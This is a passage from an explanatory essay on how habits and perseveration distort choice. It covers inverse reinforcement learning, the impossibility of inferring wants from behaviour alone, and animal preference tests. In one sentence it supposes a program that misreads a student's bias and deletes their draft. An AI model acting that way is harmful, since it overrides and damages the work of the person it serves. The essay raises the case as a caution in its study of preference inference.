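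Govoni and colleagues mention an argument from evolutionary game theory that an animal can benefit from behaving consistently because others can then predict it. Repetition would then have some value even when it earns less direct reward. The language models that Wang and colleagues tested were predictable in this sense. With the least random settings, DeepSeek repeated its last choice between equal options about 97% of the time.

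Copying a suboptimal habit helps here only if people expect the habit or can learn it, and if predicting the agent is worth the reward it gives up. Someone working with a robot might prefer that it keep to its usual route rather than switch after every small delay. But the habit becomes harmful when the route is blocked and the robot keeps trying it. A simple rule against frequent switching would make the robot just as predictable, and an engineer could set the rule's strength without data from mice.

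### Learning better

If the aim is more reward or faster adaptation, copying a suboptimal animal habit usually hurts performance. The primacy bias is one of the most animal-like features of deep reinforcement learning, and reducing it with resets raised robot-control scores by about a third. Reinforcement learning made Gemma repeat itself less and earn more reward.

The best argument for copying an animal's habit is that it may compensate for a limitation the machine shares, as perseveration did for weak reward learning in Lebedeva and colleagues' simulated mice. Saving memory, as policy compression does, could matter in a small device. An agent with noisy rewards and little data might also benefit from a tendency to repeat its choices. But an engineer can often remove the limitation instead, and then the habit may no longer help.

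Habits may be more useful to an artificial agent as a second learning system alongside reward learning than as a flaw added to it. Greenstreet and colleagues' simulated agents learned faster when they used action prediction errors as well as reward learning. But if the correct turn then changed, repetition would keep strengthening the old turn until reward learning adjusted. To keep the faster start, an engineer would need a way to weaken the habit when rewards drop.

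## Working out what a person or animal wants from history-laden choices

A machine meant to serve an animal, rather than just copy it, has to infer what the animal wants, and the main evidence is usually the animal's behaviour. Much the same applies to serving people, who find it hard to state their preferences in full.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is an attempt to work out what a person or animal wants from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse method looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour observed. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Stuart Russell suggested when introducing the idea that it could help model human and animal behaviour. In a well-known early application, engineers inferred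 a reward function from expert helicopter flights and used it to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

These methods typically assume that the chooser is optimal apart from random errors, as *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes. The chooser should then pick better options more often, so the methods run the softmax rule backwards to infer an option's value from how often it is chosen. If a rat presses the left lever 73% of the time, the log odds are about 1. An observer who assumes that β is 2 would infer that the left lever is worth 0.5 more to the rat than the right one, while an observer who assumes that β is 10 would infer a difference of only 0.1. Neither can determine β from the presses alone. Both would conclude that the rat prefers the left lever, but they could be wrong if the rat also tends to repeat its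 presses.

### How a habit passes for a wish

In the worked example based on the wheel-turning mice, the log odds of turning right were +1.47 after five failures on the right. Past choices contributed +1.59 and reward learning −0.12. An observer who assumes only value drives choice, with β at 1, would conclude that the right side is worth 1.47 more to the agent than the left, although the agent's reward learning slightly favours the left. Watching longer might not help, because the agent can keep turning right about 80% of the time without any reward.

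Perseveration also distorts the apparent strength of a preference, even when the observer gets its direction right. While the right side was the better one, the agent chose it roughly 85% of the time, or with log odds of 1.73. Reward learning contributed only 0.36 to that total. The observer would therefore overstate the preference nearly fivefold, which matters if a machine has to weigh that preference against something else the animal wants.

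An observer who knows about the action kernel can subtract its contribution, which leaves 1.47 − 1.59 = −0.12. But this difference is small compared with the two numbers, so underestimating the kernel's contribution by more than about 8% makes the agent seem to prefer the right again. This error is likely, because Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that a common way of fitting these models underestimates the kernel's weight.

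The observer also has to identify the right bias, because positivity bias and an action kernel can both produce excess repetition, as Hoxha and colleagues point out. A machine serving a rat has to allow for a mistaken belief about the reward a lever gives if the rat has a positivity bias, but for a habit if the rat has an action kernel.

A mouse wants sugar water, but even the reward-based part of the log odds reflects only where it has recently found some. A machine that knew the water had moved to the left could help the mouse by showing it the left side, even if the mouse still expected water on the right.

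### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

In these examples, we already knew how the agent chose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who does not know this. The paper splits an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns wants into actions, including all the chooser's biases. It shows that any reward function can explain any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

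The proof takes one line. Choose any reward function, and pair it with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are. Here are four explanations of the same wheel-turning mouse:

| What the mouse wants | How it turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| Sugar water | Learns from reward, but also repeats its past turns |
| Nothing | Makes the turns it makes, whatever it wants |
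| To make exactly the turns it makes | Perfectly |
| To avoid sugar water | As in the first row, but pursuing the opposite of what it wants |

All four predict the same turns, so more observation cannot distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the chooser would do in every situation. They also note that the argument covers behaviour that depends on history, because one can count the whole history as part of the situation.

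If a machine must choose one of two levers for a rat and has no idea which the rat wants, it can limit its worst possible loss only by choosing at random, and even then it may lose half of what was at stake. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, in general, no strategy can guarantee a loss below half of the worst possible one.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the second and third rows of the table, although they look like the kind of cheat that scientists usually reject in favour of something simpler. Both rows do very well on the standard mathematical measure of simplicity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the mouse's behaviour, and the second row adds only "wants nothing" to that. The fourth row is only slightly longer than the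 first, because it adds just two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the cheats. A full account of a person's biases would have to give the size of each bias in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational.

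They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what choosers are likely to want and how sensibly they act, which observation alone cannot supply. People must already share many of these, since they often agree about what someone else wants. Animal experiments depend on them too. For example, researchers restrict a mouse's access to water and assume that it then wants to drink. Few people would object to that assumption, and it rules out the last three rows of the table. Wants may therefore still be knowable, but the argument shows that a program cannot discover them just by getting better at predicting behaviour.

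### Assuming a particular bias

One option is to tell the program which biases to expect. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. If a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its face value, then 100 dollars today is worth more than 110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but 110 dollars in 31 days is worth more than 100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). So a person with this bias makes plans and then abandons them when a temptation is near.

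Their program considered many combinations of wants, beliefs and biases, and calculated how probable each was given a person's actions. In one example, a simulated walker ended up at a doughnut shop on two trips and at a vegetarian café on one. A program that allowed only random errors inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts. The program that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, since on the two doughnut-shop trips the walker may have set out for the café and given in when passing the doughnut shop.

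Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar walks, and the participants gave temptation the highest ratings. They had first seen the walker go to the café twice, which encouraged them to think of doughnuts as a temptation. Their agreement with the program shows that it reflects some of the assumptions people make about each other, but the walker was fictional and had no real preference to check the program's answer against.

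The same method could include an action kernel as one of the possible biases. It would then have to use the same choices to estimate both the kernel and what the person or animal wants, with the small margin for error described above.

### Learning the bias from data

Assuming the wrong bias can be dangerous. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after some sleepless nights. A program that attributes this to a preference for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

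Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner with a neural network. They simulated twelve kinds of chooser moving through small mazes with rewards in some squares, including optimal, short-sighted and overconfident ones, each with and without random errors. Their program inferred the rewards, and they measured how well an agent would do by pursuing them, as a percentage of the best possible score:

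| How the program modelled the chooser | Optimal chooser | Optimal apart from random errors | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 87.3% | 8.5% | 67.0% |
| Assumed to make random errors | 73.9% | 90.7% | 79.7% |
| Learned from mazes with known rewards | 86.9% | 91.4% | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 88.5% | 91.3% | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
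| Exact calculation for an optimal chooser, no network | 98.1% | 8.7% | 71.9% |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming a wrong one. But because the network planned only approximately, it did about 11 percentage points worse than the exact calculation when the chooser was optimal. Shah and colleagues thought this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

The fifth row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without known rewards or a starting assumption that the chooser was competent, the program learned almost nothing about what the chooser wanted. Yet when the researchers moved the maze walls, it was the best at predicting what an optimal chooser would do. It got 72% of the moves right, compared with 62% for the program that had learned from known rewards.

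Researchers who study animals often have tasks with known rewards. They could measure how strongly a mouse perseverates when working for water, then use that measurement to interpret its choice between two kinds of bedding. This works only if the mouse chooses in the same way in both tasks. Shah and colleagues call that a strong assumption for people, and it also looks doubtful for rodents because their perseveration varies so much between tasks.

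### When a bias helps the observer

Perfectly rational choices may reveal little about how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Suppose two people both value tea at 3, but the first values coffee at 1 and the second values it at 2.9. If both are perfectly rational, they will always choose tea, and an observer cannot tell them apart. If both choose by a softmax rule with β at 1, the first will choose tea 88% of the time and the second 52%, so an observer can infer how strongly each prefers tea from how often they choose coffee.

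Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that many biases can make a chooser's rewards easier to infer if the observer models the biases correctly. They simulated eight kinds of biased chooser in small random environments. With enough data, seven of the eight revealed more about their rewards than a rational chooser did, at least at some strength of the bias. The exception was the chooser with a distorted response to gains and losses.

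They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, who had one of four possible sets of preferences. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever those preferences were, but one who planned only three steps ahead would drive off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough. Converted to probabilities, the published scores show that the observer typically gave the true preferences a 50% chance when the driver planned three steps ahead and 25%, no better than guessing, when the driver planned seven.

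When the choosers were systematically biased but the program assumed they made only random errors, its conclusions were sometimes less accurate than its guess before watching any choices. In many cases, the program did much better if it assumed the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength.

The simulated biases did not include perseveration, which probably doesn't help in this way. An action kernel depends on past choices, which the observer has already seen, so it adds no new information about what the animal wants. It also makes each choice more predictable and therefore less informative. A choice made when the chance of turning right is near 50% carries about 1.6 times as much information about a small difference in value as one made when the chance is 81%. Even with a perfect model of the kernel, the observer would need about 1.6 times as many trials to learn the same amount from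 the perseverating agent.

### A chooser who is still learning

All these methods assume that the chooser's policy is fixed, but an animal in an experiment is often still learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied this case mathematically in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They first considered a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. An observer can identify what such a learner likes best by assuming that it prefers whatever it chose last, with a total error at most slightly larger than the learner's own.

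The observer can be certain only of the learner's favourite option. A learner that always chooses the first option may care only about that option, or may like them all equally. To work out how much a learner prefers one option to another, the observer needs a different assumption. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the observer can do this if the learner follows a softmax rule and its value estimates approach the truth quickly enough. The observer can then count how often the learner picks each option and convert those frequencies into values.

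Neither assumption fits the wheel-turning mice well. A hundred trials into a block, they still chose the worse side a quarter of the time, so their losses were not obviously heading towards zero. Converting choice frequencies into values would produce the fivefold overstatement described earlier, because the frequencies include the effect of the kernel. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave the study of learners with more realistic limitations to future work.

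### Inferring the changing wants of mice

Researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to animals, including pigeons, seabirds and worms. Most early studies assumed that what an animal wants stays the same, which is unrealistic for a mouse that drinks, explores and goes home to rest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SWIRL, a method that lets an animal's wants change and depend on the past.

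SWIRL divides an animal's behaviour into stretches, each governed by its own reward function. It accounts for history in two ways: the chance of switching to a new reward function depends on where the animal is, and the reward for going somewhere can depend on where the animal has just been. Ke and colleagues describe it as the first inverse reinforcement-learning method with history-dependent rewards and policies.

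Ke and colleagues tested the model on recordings of ten thirsty mice that explored a dark maze for seven hours. The maze had 127 locations, one of which supplied water at most once every 90 seconds. They cut the recordings into 238 sequences of 500 steps, fitted the model to 80% of them, and used it to predict the rest. Three reward functions, which they named "water", "home" and "explore", worked well. Both kinds of history improved the predictions, and remembering three or four locations worked better than remembering two.

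In the explore mode, the inferred reward for arriving at the water port from elsewhere was 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the mouse was there, the inferred reward was 1.0 for leaving and only 0.4 for staying. These values make sense because the port had just run dry, but they also show how a belief can end up in the reward function. The mouse may want water just as much as before and leave because it has learned that no more is coming.

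A habit could also end up in the inferred rewards. Ke and colleagues assume that the mice acted optimally for those rewards, because mice in this maze learned the best route to the water within an hour. If a mouse follows a familiar path out of habit alone, SWIRL can fit this behaviour only by assigning reward to the path. Letting rewards depend on history gives it more ways to do this, and moves it closer to the explanation that the mouse wants to do exactly what it does. In a simulated test, only the full version of SWIRL recovered the true rewards accurately, but the simulated animal was optimal apart from random errors. SWIRL was also robust when the researchers scrambled 30% of the data at random, but perseveration is systematic, so a better test would simulate a mouse that repeats its routes regardless of reward.

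Accounting for history did not always help. Ke and colleagues used recordings of mice wandering around an empty arena to predict each mouse's next movement, such as sniffing after running. Letting the reward depend on the previous movement made the predictions worse. The researchers attribute this partly to merging repeated movements when they prepared the data, which obscured the time between them.

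These recordings also included dopamine measurements, so the inferred rewards can be checked against dopamine as well as behaviour. The inferred rewards correlated with dopamine at 0.48 and 0.40 in two of the five modes, and at 0.04 to 0.27 in the others. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.3 on data from the same experiment. The check is weak, because dopamine can also track movement and prediction errors, and a large dopamine response doesn't necessarily mean the mouse wanted what it was doing.

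### Changing what the animal has done before

Experiments can reduce the ambiguity by breaking the link between past actions and past rewards. Suppose an experimenter blocks the wheel in one direction, so that the mouse has to turn right ten times, and rewards every other turn. In the worked model, reward learning stays close to zero because successes and failures balance, while the kernel rises to 1.30. When both directions are available again, the model turns right about 78% of the time, compared with about 22% after ten forced left turns. The rewards were the same in both sessions, so the difference comes from repetition.

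Forcing turns works only if forced actions affect the kernel as free ones do. If repetition depends on choosing freely, as biased learning in people seems to, this method would lead us to underestimate it. A gentler method is to leave both directions open and vary the rewards, so that the mouse makes many turns to one side for small rewards or few turns for large ones.

Response times could be another clue to preference, because people and animals usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. In the wheel-turning mice, however, a fast choice was a sign of habit, so an observer who took it as a sign of strong preference would have been wrong. The link between speed and habit was also too weak for an observer to infer much from any single turn.

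The programs described above do not run such experiments. Those of Evans, Shah, Chan, Ke and their colleagues learn only by observing behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list as an open question what an observer could gain by also being able to act.

### Asking animals what they prefer

Animal welfare scientists use *preference tests* to find out what animals want. An animal chooses between two things, such as two kinds of flooring, and the researcher records which it picks or where it spends its time. Like inverse reinforcement learning, this method assumes that animals choose what they prefer, and welfare scientists have long known of ways this assumption can fail.

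Side bias can hide an animal's preference. Suppose a hen mildly prefers litter to wire flooring, which adds 0.5 to the log odds of choosing litter. It also favours whatever is on its right, which adds 1 when the litter is on the right and subtracts 1 when it is on the left. The hen will choose the litter 82% of the time when it is on the right and 38% when it is on the left. A researcher who always put the litter on the left would conclude that the hen prefers wire. Testing both arrangements and averaging the log odds gives (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5, the true preference.

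If the hen also perseverates, the results depend on how the researcher swaps the sides. If the litter stays on one side for a long block of trials, the hen may keep going to that side after the swap and seem to have changed its mind about litter. If the sides swap at random from trial to trial, a habit of going right will favour litter and wire equally often. But random swaps cannot cancel out a habit of choosing litter itself, because a hen with that habit will choose litter whichever side it is on.

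Familiarity is harder to deal with. A hen raised on wire may avoid litter because it is unfamiliar, and so never find out what it is like, as in the hot stove effect. Giving every hen some time on both floors before the test reduces this problem. Researchers can also raise some hens on each floor and compare them. If both groups choose litter, familiarity cannot be the whole explanation.

If each group prefers the floor it grew up on, the researcher could treat familiarity as a distortion and average the two groups, as with side bias. But growing up on wire may have changed what a hen wants, in which case the average describes neither group. The researcher cannot tell which interpretation is right from the hens' choices alone, because the answer depends on which influences count as part of a preference. Deciding that requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

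A preference test also compares only the options on offer, and an animal may dislike both. Welfare scientists therefore measure how hard an animal will work for something, for example by making it push open a heavier and heavier door to reach it. An animal that pushes as hard for something as it does for food presumably wants it strongly. This measure has some of the same problems, since an animal that has pushed the door many times may continue partly from habit.

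Finally, what an animal prefers may not be good for it, as with the pigeons that chose a 20% chance of food over a 50% chance. Swapping the sides would not remove this preference, because it depended on the lights that signalled food. A machine that gave the pigeons what they chose would leave them with less than half the food they could have had. One that always gave them the 50% option would feed them better, but would overrule a choice they made consistently and with plenty of experience of both options.
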